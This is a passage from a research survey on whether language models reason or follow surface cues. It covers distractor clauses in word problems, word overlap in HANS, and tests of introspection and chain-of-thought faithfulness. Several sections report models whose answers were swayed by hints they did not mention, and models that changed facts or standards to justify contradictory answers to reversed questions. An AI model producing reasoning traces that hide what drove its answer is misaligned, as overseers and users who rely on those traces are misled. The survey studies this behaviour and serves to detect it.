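| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The correct value is 64 everywhere, and the largest models came no closer to it than the smallest.

A single $z$ may predict every answer a model gives about a coin today and still miss how those answers will change after more tosses. Predicting those changes takes at least a second number for the weight, which would have to depend on the question. In some small models, even the content of the belief depended on how the researchers measured it. When Llama 3.1 8B continued a sequence of 64 tosses, its predictions followed the share of heads quite closely, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect, but a stated probability of heads had almost no effect on its predictions.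 When the researchers instead asked the three smallest models for an estimate, the answers followed stated information much more closely than the record of tosses.

Li and colleagues propose that these models keep no count of the evidence behind an answer and instead re-estimate its weight each time from the text in their context. Results from three of the open models support this. When these models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. Their answers then gave the 64 observations the weight of 58 to 67, in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total.

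Three current proprietary models did better than most of the open models did without reasoning. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the summary and the record a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record. Their replies alone don't show whether the models kept track of the evidence or counted it in a reasoning step before answering. Claude Opus 5.5 always takes such a step.

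## Telling reasoning from surface cues

A single number can predict many of a model's answers even if it has little to do with the truth. For example, a model that judged patients' risk of disease by the length of their medical notes could state probabilities, place bets and recommend screenings that were all consistent with one another. Because consistency can't reveal whether a model relies on a surface cue like this, researchers look for cases where the cue and the truth lead to different answers.

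### What makes a cue superficial

Whether a cue is superficial depends on the task. In *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022) count "not" as a superficial cue in a set of film reviews where the negative ones contain it, as in "I did not like the movie". This is an odd choice, because "not" is what makes that review negative. It would be a surface cue if the model also classified "not bad at all" as negative. In another dataset they mention, models used "not" to pick the right reason for an argument, and their accuracy fell to chance when researchers made the word equally common in right and wrong choices.

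Surface cues are often right. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined sentence pairs from MNLI, a training set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Among pairs in which every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, the second sentence followed in 2,158 and didn't in only 261. A model that always treated this overlap as a sign that the second sentence follows would be right on 89% of these pairs, so training would do little to teach it a better method.

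Using a cue also does not rule out reasoning. A student who has noticed that the longest option is usually correct may still reason through most exam questions and use length only to break ties.

### Four versions of one problem

An experimenter can separate the effects of reasoning and surface cues by independently varying whether the cue is present and whether the correct answer changes. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) provides a suitable problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Mirzadeh and colleagues added that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average, which doesn't change the total, but both OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

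The cue here is probably the phrase "but five of them", since school problems often introduce a number this way when it has to be subtracted. Two more versions complete the design:

| | Correct total is still 190 | Correct total is now 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Without "but five of them" | The original problem | Oliver picks 53 kiwis on Saturday instead of 58 |
| With "but five of them" | "...were a bit smaller than average" | "...were rotten, so he threw them away" |

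Different strategies give different sets of answers:

| Strategy | Original | 53 on Saturday | Smaller kiwis | Rotten kiwis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what each clause means | 190 | 185 | 190 | 185 |
| Subtract any number that follows "but" | 190 | 185 | 185 | 185 |
| Ignore everything after "but" | 190 | 185 | 190 | 190 |
| Recall the answer to the original | 190 | 190 | 190 | 190 |

A model that always subtracts fails only on the question about smaller kiwis. The question about rotten kiwis, where subtracting is correct, matters just as much. Without it, a developer could train a model to skip odd-looking clauses, and the model would seem to understand what it reads.

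Real models usually mix reasoning with reliance on surface cues. If a model solves 95% of the other versions but subtracts the irrelevant number in 30% of problems like the one about smaller kiwis, it can do the arithmetic, but the cue affects its answers. The extra clause also makes the problem longer, which could cause errors by itself. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) controls for this by adding neutral clauses of the same length that contain the same numbers.

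### Word overlap

McCoy and colleagues used half of this design in HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that all contain the overlap cue. In half of the pairs, the second sentence follows from the first, as in "The lawyer was advised by the actor" and "The actor advised the lawyer". In the other half it doesn't, as in "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right on HANS when the second sentence followed from the first. When it didn't, their accuracy was mostly under 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. The models did well on MNLI's own test questions, many of which lack the word overlap found in HANS, so they hadn't simply learned to say that everything follows.

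Researchers took this to show that the models had learned shortcuts instead of inference, but BERT may already have had the information it needed. McCoy and colleagues note that the same version of BERT did well on tests that require telling a sentence's subject from its object, yet it scored 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". Adding HANS-like examples to the training data made the failures less severe. So training on MNLI seems to have done too little to make BERT use information it already had.

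Kavumba and colleagues later trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on only 16 MNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs where the cue helps and 7.4% on those where it misleads. Because there were so few examples, much of its reliance on the cue may have come from its earlier training. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so we can infer little about current assistants from this result. They would very probably get these pairs right, but that wouldn't be strong evidence of reasoning, because HANS has been public for seven years and may be in their training data.

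### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The scores of the 25 models they tested varied across the 50 resulting sets. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores, for example, were more than 12 percentage points apart. They considered this a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone could produce it. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question has a standard deviation of

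$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

on a set of 100, and its best and worst scores in 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart.

The lower averages are better evidence. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original questions, especially when the numbers changed, which suggests that some had been trained on the originals. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B.

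Irrelevant clauses like the one about smaller kiwis lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%. Even OpenAI's o1-preview did significantly worse. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, without the clause, mostly didn't help. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

This claim hasn't held up well for language models in general. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the same 100 original questions. The last column gives more weight to questions whose text changed more.

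| Model | Original questions | With irrelevant sentences |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 68.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 72.9% |

Only GPT-4o mini was badly distracted. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model, wasn't distracted at all, so resistance to irrelevant text doesn't simply increase with ability. This test doesn't directly repeat the 2024 one, whose clauses were designed to look relevant. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) includes a conversation in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use information from irrelevant sentences containing numbers.

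Golsefid also found that when a question rested on an impossible premise, the stronger models (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini) pointed this out only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. The familiar form of a word problem may be enough to trigger the calculation. But school problems often have unrealistic premises, so accepting the premise may be a reasonable way to read the question.

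Qu and Gomes studied what happens inside Llama 3.3 70B when an irrelevant clause misleads it. They argue that the model first reduces the story to an abstract structure, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates. The clause disrupts the planning stage, so in the kiwi problem the model would have the right numbers but a plan with one subtraction too many. Strengthening a group of attention heads (components that move information between words) that worked against the wrong plan corrected about half of the failures. Disabling these heads ruined the model's performance on problems it normally solves. So in this model, the part that the surface cue misleads also helps it solve problems correctly.

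### Cues that models mention

Surface cues would be easy to find if reasoning models wrote down every cue they used. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested how often models acknowledge a cue's influence. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as the remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer. Another model then judged whether the reasoning trace described the cue's influence, which required more than repeating the professor's opinion.

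This table gives the percentage of switches for which the trace did so. The last column gives the best result among the models without special training in reasoning. Those models also wrote out their steps.

| Cue | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen QwQ | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 59 | 47 | 68 | 13 |
| Black square beside an option | 25 | 17 | 35 | 3 |
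| Long argument for an option | 34 | 16 | 47 | 2 |
| Different answer inserted as the model's own | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1, mentioned the professor only 7% of the time. The cues changed roughly 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers, but models also changed 1% to 5% of their answers for no particular reason. In those cases there was no influence to mention, so the true rates may be slightly higher than the table suggests. Even so, a trace that doesn't mention a cue is poor evidence that the model didn't use it. Comparing answers with and without the cue is much more reliable, and it doesn't depend on when during the trace the cue takes effect.

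Some of these cues may not be superficial. A professor's opinion is evidence, and so are the other agents' answers in the tests by Xu and colleagues. The black square had marked the correct option in every earlier example in the prompt, so a model that wrote that it should follow the pattern made a reasonable inference. The square is a surface cue if the task is to show knowledge of the subject, but not if it is to guess which answer the examiner will accept.

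### Phrases that go with confidence

A model's reasoning trace can also supply surface cues. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" after each trace and measured the model's confidence as the probability of the option it chose. They then looked in the traces for phrases of one to five words that predicted this confidence.

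In a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, confidence was higher after phrases such as "options hmm" and "answer wait let", and lower after "really stuck". The analysis left out common words such as "me" and "the". Across the reasoning models, the phrases most closely linked to confidence often had little connection with accuracy. Some phrases shared by several models were meaningless repetitions, such as "step step".

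It is less clear whether the phrases cause the confidence. Several of those linked to low confidence, including "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", look like signs of a mathematics question, which may be harder. Ozaki and colleagues also told the models either to use or to avoid the five phrases most linked to high confidence. They report that using the phrases made the models more overconfident. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank in five of the seven models when they were told to use the phrases, and in six when they were told to avoid them. Because opposite instructions had a similar effect, the cause may be the extra instruction rather than the phrases. A test that made the phrases less likely without instructing the model gives better evidence that they affect confidence. It narrowed the gap in several models while mostly preserving their accuracy.

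### Claims that models can introspect

Surface cues can also make a model appear to know its own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined three earlier experiments that seemed to show such knowledge.

Li Ji-An and colleagues labelled sentences according to a model's own activations, showed the model some examples and had it label new sentences. Llama 3.1 did better than chance. But the labels came from a probe trained to detect wrongdoing, so a model could do well by noticing that "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" describes something wrong. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels instead, Llama did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label. This control removes the surface explanation, but an arbitrary pattern may also be harder to learn from examples, even for a model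 with some access to its own activations.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how strongly their activations favoured a known fact over a false claim in the prompt, such as that France's capital is Rome. Gemma 3 27B picked the correct level out of three 48% of the time. A simple classifier that received only the model's initial encoding of the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. The classifier learned from 450 examples and Gemma saw only 30, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the names alone clearly carry much of the information.

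The third experiment is Jack Lindsey's. He reported that Anthropic's Claude models could sometimes detect when he had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, then added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Llama often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and neither, they couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart. Singh and colleagues suggest that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual, though the researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude model Lindsey had used.

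A weakness of the three-option test is that the model can read the manipulated prompt, so it could recognise those trials without introspection. Llama and Gemma still failed. Llama chose the injected thought too often and Gemma chose "neither", so part of the failure may come from how they handle the options.

### Can behaviour settle the matter?

Singh and colleagues also argue that no behavioural test could establish introspection in the strong sense, which they define as a second-order process, a computation about another of the system's own computations. Ordinary processing could in principle produce the same answers, so they also want evidence from inside the model.

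Behaviour cannot logically prove that a model introspects, because Block's conversation machine could give every answer an introspective person would give. But the same reasoning would stop anyone from establishing through behaviour that other people introspect. Experiments usually make one explanation more likely than another without proving it. Suppose a model that understands the clauses solves 95% of new problems like the one about smaller kiwis, while a model that relies on the cue solves half. Twenty correct answers in a row would then favour understanding over reliance on the cue by a factor of $(0.95/0.5)^{20}$, or about 376,000. They would not count against an explanation that predicts the same answers, which is the situation that worries Singh and colleagues.

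The models' answers in the paper's new trials were enough to undermine the earlier conclusions, which shows how much can be learned from behaviour alone. Looking inside a model doesn't automatically settle the question. The paper points out that a mechanism for detecting anomalies, which Uzay Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, fits both explanations.

The claim holds for introspection as they define it, because their definition is about mechanism, but it doesn't carry over to every question about surface cues. Some of those questions are about behaviour. Comparing a model's answers to the four versions of the problem can show, for the cases tested, whether they depend on the phrase "but five of them" or on what happened to the kiwis.

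### Similar errors in people

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, reject the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching. They argue that people also reason about everyday situations largely by matching them to familiar patterns, so a model that makes errors because of irrelevant details may still be reasoning.

In one study, 142 people and 46 models answered short problems with two possible answers. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. Turning around makes no difference, and replacing Chicago with a painting shouldn't matter either. But both people and models did worse on problems about nearby objects such as paintings. People were right 71% of the time overall, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2 and 90% for DeepSeek-R1. Gemma 4 12B had the most human pattern of errors but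 scored 61%. Its results across types of problem had a correlation of 0.89 with people's. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness isn't the whole explanation.

Some of these errors are debatable. In one problem, a stew is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the stew gets either warmer or colder. Fewer than 1% of people gave the intended answer, "colder". When coffee replaced the stew, 79% did. Most readers probably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there is little other reason to mention the stove. Since nearly everyone gave the same unintended answer, the problem may be badly worded.

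Similar errors also don't imply similar mechanisms. Models learn from text written by people, so they could pick up human assumptions about stews and stoves without processing them as people do. Studdiford and Lupyan therefore identified attention heads in the models that responded mainly to content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others that responded mainly to the relation, such as north or south. Disabling the content heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while disabling the relation heads had less effect than disabling randomly chosen heads.

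This is decent evidence that content-sensitive processing produces the human-like pattern in Gemma, and the same result held across 15 open models. But the content heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect everything that follows, and the randomly chosen heads weren't matched by layer. The models also had heads that tracked abstract relations, so the result doesn't show that they lack general knowledge of how the world works. The study didn't examine the internal processing of the human participants, or of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which avoided many of the human errors.

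The finding makes it less likely that related answers from models like Gemma come from a single source. If the model answers the Chicago and painting questions partly through different attention heads, it may have no single state representing that turning around leaves directions unchanged, even when it gets both questions right.

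## Ways to isolate the answering step

Knowing only that a model got the Chicago question right and the painting question wrong doesn't show where the error occurred in the second run. Researchers can find out in several ways, most of which need only the model's text.

A run has up to four parts. Given "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", the model reads the prompt, recalls facts such as the two lengths, writes a reasoning trace if it uses one, and settles on "yes" or "no". The last part is the answering step, in which the model turns the prompt, its stored knowledge and any trace into a final answer. The parts overlap, since a model can recall a length halfway through its trace and may lean towards "yes" before writing anything. Experimenters can't separate the answering step from the rest of the run, but they can change one of its inputs at a time while holding the others fixed.

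Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, describe a run as two draws. The model first produces a trace $r$ from a question $q$ and some context $C_1$. It then produces an answer $a$ from the question, a context $C_2$ and a trace $\tilde r$:

$$r \sim p(r \mid q, C_1), \qquad a \sim p(a \mid q, C_2, \tilde r).$$

In an ordinary run, the two contexts are the same and $\tilde r$ is the trace the model has just written. To study the second draw alone, the experimenter has to keep the model, question and answer options fixed and change either the context or the trace, but not both. If the model writes a new trace after the change, a different answer could come from either draw. Chance can also change an answer, so each condition needs several samples.

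### Asking in fresh contexts

Fresh contexts prevent copying and also let an experimenter compare what a model can recognise with what it relies on when it answers. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) did this with 500 fictional cases in which two sources disagree, for example about whether a binder is in the upper or the lower cabinet. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier cases and the other in four of eight. In one call, the researchers asked the model which source had the better record. In a separate call, with the same case but none of the model's earlier answers, they asked which cabinet the evidence favoured. They then swapped the two records and asked again.

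Other things being equal, a report from the first source beats a contrary report from the second by odds of seven to one, so a reader who relied on the records would change cabinets after the swap. These are results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled cases:

| Model | Recognised the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |
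| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |

Qwen3.8-27B could read and compare the records, but they had no effect on its choice. In the related Qwen3.5-27B, the effect of the swap rose from 1 point to 26 when Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts just before the question. It reached 64 when they also organised the facts by source and added a rule for weighing evidence that mentioned the sources' records. So the model could use the records, but usually didn't unless something drew attention to them.

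Asking a model about the records draws its attention to them. When it chose a cabinet in an earlier call, it may never have compared the two sources, so the answering step would have had no comparison result to ignore. Tests in two fresh contexts can show that a model is able to work something out, but not that it did so in the run being studied. The differences between models are also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without reasoning and the commercial ones at their providers' settings.

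An older method splits a single question into parts and answers them in fresh contexts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an early Claude model, for example, whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model wrote two subquestions about dates and answered each in a separate call. It then chose the answer in a final call that included both dates. The calls about dates didn't contain the original question, so the model couldn't adjust a date to suit an answer it already favoured.

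This made the final answer depend more on the written steps. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted a mistake in the steps, the answer changed 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary reasoning. Keeping the right answer isn't always a bad sign, since the model may have noticed the mistake. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 9 points instead of 21. The remaining drop presumably came from the calls that still contained the original question. The method also lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 86.0% to 81.8%, and the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own.

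### Separating the trace from the answer

Li and colleagues gave a model a trace that supported one answer and a passage that supported another. They took questions that come with supporting passages and edited the passages so that a different answer became correct, in one case by changing the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. The model wrote a trace from the edited passage, and they restored the original passage before it answered.

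The model answered in two set-ups. In the first, it continued the same run, with the old trace placed where its reasoning normally goes. In the second, it received the question, the trace and then the passage in a separate call with reasoning switched off. The table shows how often three models followed the current passage on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. The last two columns show how much removing the trace lowered accuracy when the trace and passage agreed.

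| Model | Followed passage, same run | Followed passage, separate call | Loss without trace, same run | Loss without trace, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 4.7 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 5.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 6.6 points | 3.7 points |

Removing the trace is a common way to test whether a model relies on it. Here that test gives similar results for both set-ups and misses the large difference between them. A model that loses its trace can often work out the answer again from the passage, so its accuracy may drop only slightly even if it had been relying on the trace. The test also can't show whether the model would follow the trace or the passage if the two disagreed.

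Removing only part of the trace is more informative. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B were nearly as accurate with only the last line as with the whole trace, and removing just that line lowered their accuracy by 3 to 9 points. Even in a fresh context, their answering step seems mostly to have repeated the conclusion they had already written in the trace. When Li and colleagues replaced the right answer in the trace with a wrong name from an irrelevant passage, 40% to 64% of the correct answers from four Qwen3 models became wrong, even though the full evidence was still there.

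The two set-ups also differ in the order of the texts, which complicates the comparison. The trace comes last in the continued run, and the passage comes last in the separate call. When Li and colleagues put the trace last in the separate call too, Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B followed the passage 31 to 36 points less often on HotpotQA, which removes most of the gap. These two models' answers therefore depended heavily on which text came last. The order mattered much less for gpt-oss-20b. Telling Qwen3-14B to check the old trace against the passage made no real difference, but having it reason again raised the share of answers that followed the passage to 87%.

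### Finding when the answer is fixed

A model that reaches its answer early may write the rest of its trace to justify it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) truncates each trace after each sentence in turn and has the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing early on, the remaining sentences probably didn't produce it.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, looked for the answer before the trace had even begun. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activations at that colon. They then averaged the activations that came before a "yes" and those that came before a "no", and took the difference:

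$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The closer a new question's activations were to the direction of $w$, the more likely the model's final answer was to be "yes". This closeness predicted answers almost perfectly on anachronisms and social norms (AUROC of at least 0.988), but less well on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning generally helped most. That fits the idea that the models worked out the logic problems in the trace but could answer many of the other questions without it.

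Predicting the answer accurately from activations doesn't show that it was already fixed. A model that is usually right will usually say "yes" when "yes" is correct, so anything in the activations that tracks plausibility will predict its answer, even if the answer isn't settled until the very end. Cox and colleagues therefore added multiples of $w$ to the activations while the models reasoned and answered, which flipped the answer in over half of cases. A model so disrupted that it picks between two options at random will also change about half of its answers, and strong pushes in random directions came close to that rate. But $w$ flipped more answers than the random directions in every case, and by a wide margin in the two largest models. In some of the flipped runs, the trace contained true premises but the answer didn't follow from them, so adding $w$ seems to have affected the answering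 step directly.

Cox and colleagues pushed along $w$ at every token after the prompt, so they showed that $w$ can influence the answer but not that the answer was already determined at the colon. Pushing only at the colon would test that better. In the one reasoning model they tried, they could decode the answer early to some extent but could hardly change it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, let the model carry on reasoning instead of making it answer early. At each step of a trace, they sampled 50 continuations and counted the share $V$ that ended in the original answer. A step's advantage is the change it makes to that share:

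$$A = V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}.$$

In one geometry problem, a step that uncovered a sign error raised the share from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier self-check in very similar words did not change it. Only about 2% of steps clearly changed the share in mathematics traces from a small Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off. With thinking on, the same model judged whether the author had behaved badly in each of 100 stories. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the share, compared with only 15% when the prompt suggested an answer.

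A step without any advantage can still be necessary, as Du and colleagues point out. Imagine a model that reliably multiplies 17 by 24 when it can write out its working:

| Point in the trace | Right if it must answer now | Right if it can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 10% | 98% |
| After 17 × 20 = 340 | 25% | 98% |
| After 17 × 4 = 68 | 97% | 99% |

The model needs both steps, but neither has much advantage, because it was going to take them anyway. Resampling shows when an outcome becomes predictable, which can be long before the model has computed it. This weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. They found that turning on the thinking mode increased the share of responses that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards, from 24% to 61%, and inferred that those problems were effectively solved before the response began. But the imaginary model's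 response would also be likely to end correctly from the first step, before the model had solved anything. Having a model answer immediately at each point, as well as letting it continue, would show whether it had already solved the problem or was only likely to.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added a further control. They took 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had adopted a wrong answer because of a misleading sentence in the prompt but had not mentioned the sentence. The sentence was an invented clinical claim for half of the traces and a bare assertion that the wrong option was correct for the rest. They cut each trace at regular intervals, put the part before the cut into a prompt with the same question but no misleading sentence, and sampled the answer 30 times. Since the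 prompt no longer contained the sentence, any remaining bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the trace.

The wrong answer reached a probability of 50% at a median of 35% of the way through the trace when the prompt contained invented evidence, compared with 72% when it contained a bare assertion. The invented evidence seems to have altered the reasoning from early on, while the assertion seems to have left much of it intact until near the conclusion. However, the sample is small, and Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these traces with ones from prompts without a misleading sentence. The probability of the final answer may also rise late in those traces, so part of the late rise after a bare assertion could be normal.

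Despite the late figure, the model may also have been headed for the wrong answer from the beginning, without any sign of this in the text, because the assertion was in its context throughout the original run. Du and colleagues' results with a suggested answer seem consistent with this. They left the suggestion in the prompt, and in most traces no step made a clear difference. The two findings come from different models and tasks, but they are compatible if a suggested answer can determine the outcome at the start and show in the trace only near the end.

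### Reversing the question

If a model settles on an answer first and finds reasons afterwards, reversing the question may reveal this. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", on subjects such as the locations of places and the release dates of films. They removed pairs where the same answer to both questions could be defended, and they put no hints in the prompts.

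One pair of questions involves the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly said "no" in 198 of 200 runs. In the trace that Arcuschin and colleagues reproduce, it reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said "no" in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those traces, it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. The model had the relevant facts both times but changed the standard it applied to them. In other pairs, models changed the facts, such as by giving the same film different release dates.

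To count such cases, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled each question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
3. The question it did worse on had a correct answer that went against this lean.

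GPT-4o mini had the highest failure rate, at 13.5% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning budget, failed on two pairs (0.04%). All three are older than today's models. Letting models answer "N/A" slightly lowered the rate for most of the models tested but didn't eliminate the failures.

The third condition is meant to link each contradiction to a general tendency, but the contradictions can create that tendency themselves. If a model says "yes" to both questions in 10 pairs out of 100 and gets the rest right, 55% of its answers are "yes", and the ten pairs then count as following a tendency that they alone produced. Measuring the tendency on half of the pairs and testing it on the other half would avoid this.

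Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the names may instead change which facts the model recalls, in which case the answer really does follow from a wrong fact. They think it more likely that the model fits its reasons to the answer, partly because models often kept the same facts for one version of a question but altered them for the other, and partly because they could detect some of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began. They don't claim to have established whether the answer or the facts came first. Recall doesn't easily explain the Ajay River case, but either explanation could account for the changed release dates.

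Ability also affects all these results, since a model that knows the facts and compares them well has fewer wrong answers to justify. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. Such a question could ask for a river that flows into the Black Sea and offer four that do. The model can't fail for lack of knowledge, so the experimenter can check whether its initial belief changes as it should when the context grows. The secret-number game also had no single right answer, but it required the model to keep its choice hidden.

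Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent, but those models also made more logical errors. A model's beliefs can therefore develop more steadily even when its reasoning looks worse, which is a reason not to judge the answering step by how orderly the trace is.

### Whether the isolated step is the normal one

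These methods may not show how a model answers in normal use. Users don't replace the evidence halfway through a run or move half a trace to another prompt, and a model may handle such unusual inputs differently from ordinary ones.

The evidence supports this worry to some extent. Given the same trace and passage, models followed the passage at rates that differed by 30 to 61 points between Li and colleagues' two set-ups. Even irrelevant text can matter. In the cabinet cases, Qwen3.5-27B's choice depended on which report came first, and Zhang and colleagues cut this effect from 42 points to 16 by adding such text before the question.

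One control is to stop a run, put the model's own trace back unedited and check that the answer stays the same. This can reveal a faulty set-up, but it can't prove that a set-up is harmless. For example, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B each had almost the same accuracy in both of Li and colleagues' set-ups when the trace and passage agreed, but the set-ups gave very different results when the trace and passage conflicted.

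Combining methods that interfere to different degrees helps more. A user might well ask a reversed question, and resampling only continues text the model wrote. Edited traces and altered activations are much further from normal use. If all these methods point to the same stage, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of one of them. What counts as normal also depends on the application. In a system where one call writes notes and another answers from them, the second call is the normal answering step.

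### A protocol for one question

Suppose a model gives the right lengths for the Danube and the Rhine but says that the Danube isn't longer. An experimenter could look for the cause as follows (the results are invented):

1. **Ask for each length in fresh contexts**, 20 times and in several wordings. The model nearly always gives about 2,850 km and 1,230 km, so it can recall both.
2. **Ask the comparison in both directions**, 20 times each, and keep the traces. The model says "no" 18 times when asked whether the Danube is longer, and 17 times when asked whether the Rhine is. It can't simply believe that the Rhine is longer, or it would have said "yes" to the second question. In 15 of the 18 wrong traces, it gives the Danube's length as 1,100 km.
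3. **Put the correct lengths in the prompt** and ask both questions again. The model now gets 39 of 40 right, so it understands the question and can compare two numbers.
4. **Ask for the lengths with the comparison in view but without a verdict**: "Someone wants to know whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. Give only the two lengths." If the model says 1,100 km here too, the comparison disturbs its recall. If it says 2,850 km, the wrong figure appears only when it also has to answer "yes" or "no".
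5. **Cut the wrong traces at several points.** At each point, have the model answer at once in some runs and continue in others. Then correct 1,100 km to 2,850 km in the trace and let the model continue from there. As a control, do the same with the figure unchanged.

The last two steps separate explanations that the answers alone can't:

| Danube's length in step 4 | Answer after the correction in step 5 | Likely explanation |
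|---|---|---|
| 1,100 km | "Yes" | The comparison disturbs recall, and the answer follows from the wrong figure |
| 2,850 km | "Yes" | An early lean towards "no" affects the figure in the trace, and the answer then follows from that figure |
| 2,850 km | "No" | The model settles on "no" regardless of the figures in its trace |
| 1,100 km | "No" | Recall fails, and the model also disregards the corrected figure |

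If the model answers "no" when it has to answer before the first sentence of the trace, that supports the second and third explanations. One pair of rivers could be a special case, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure with other pairs. The first four steps work with any model, but the fifth requires access to the trace, and Linzmayer and Elhadad note that the providers of frontier models withhold it.

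## What internal measurements add to consistent answers

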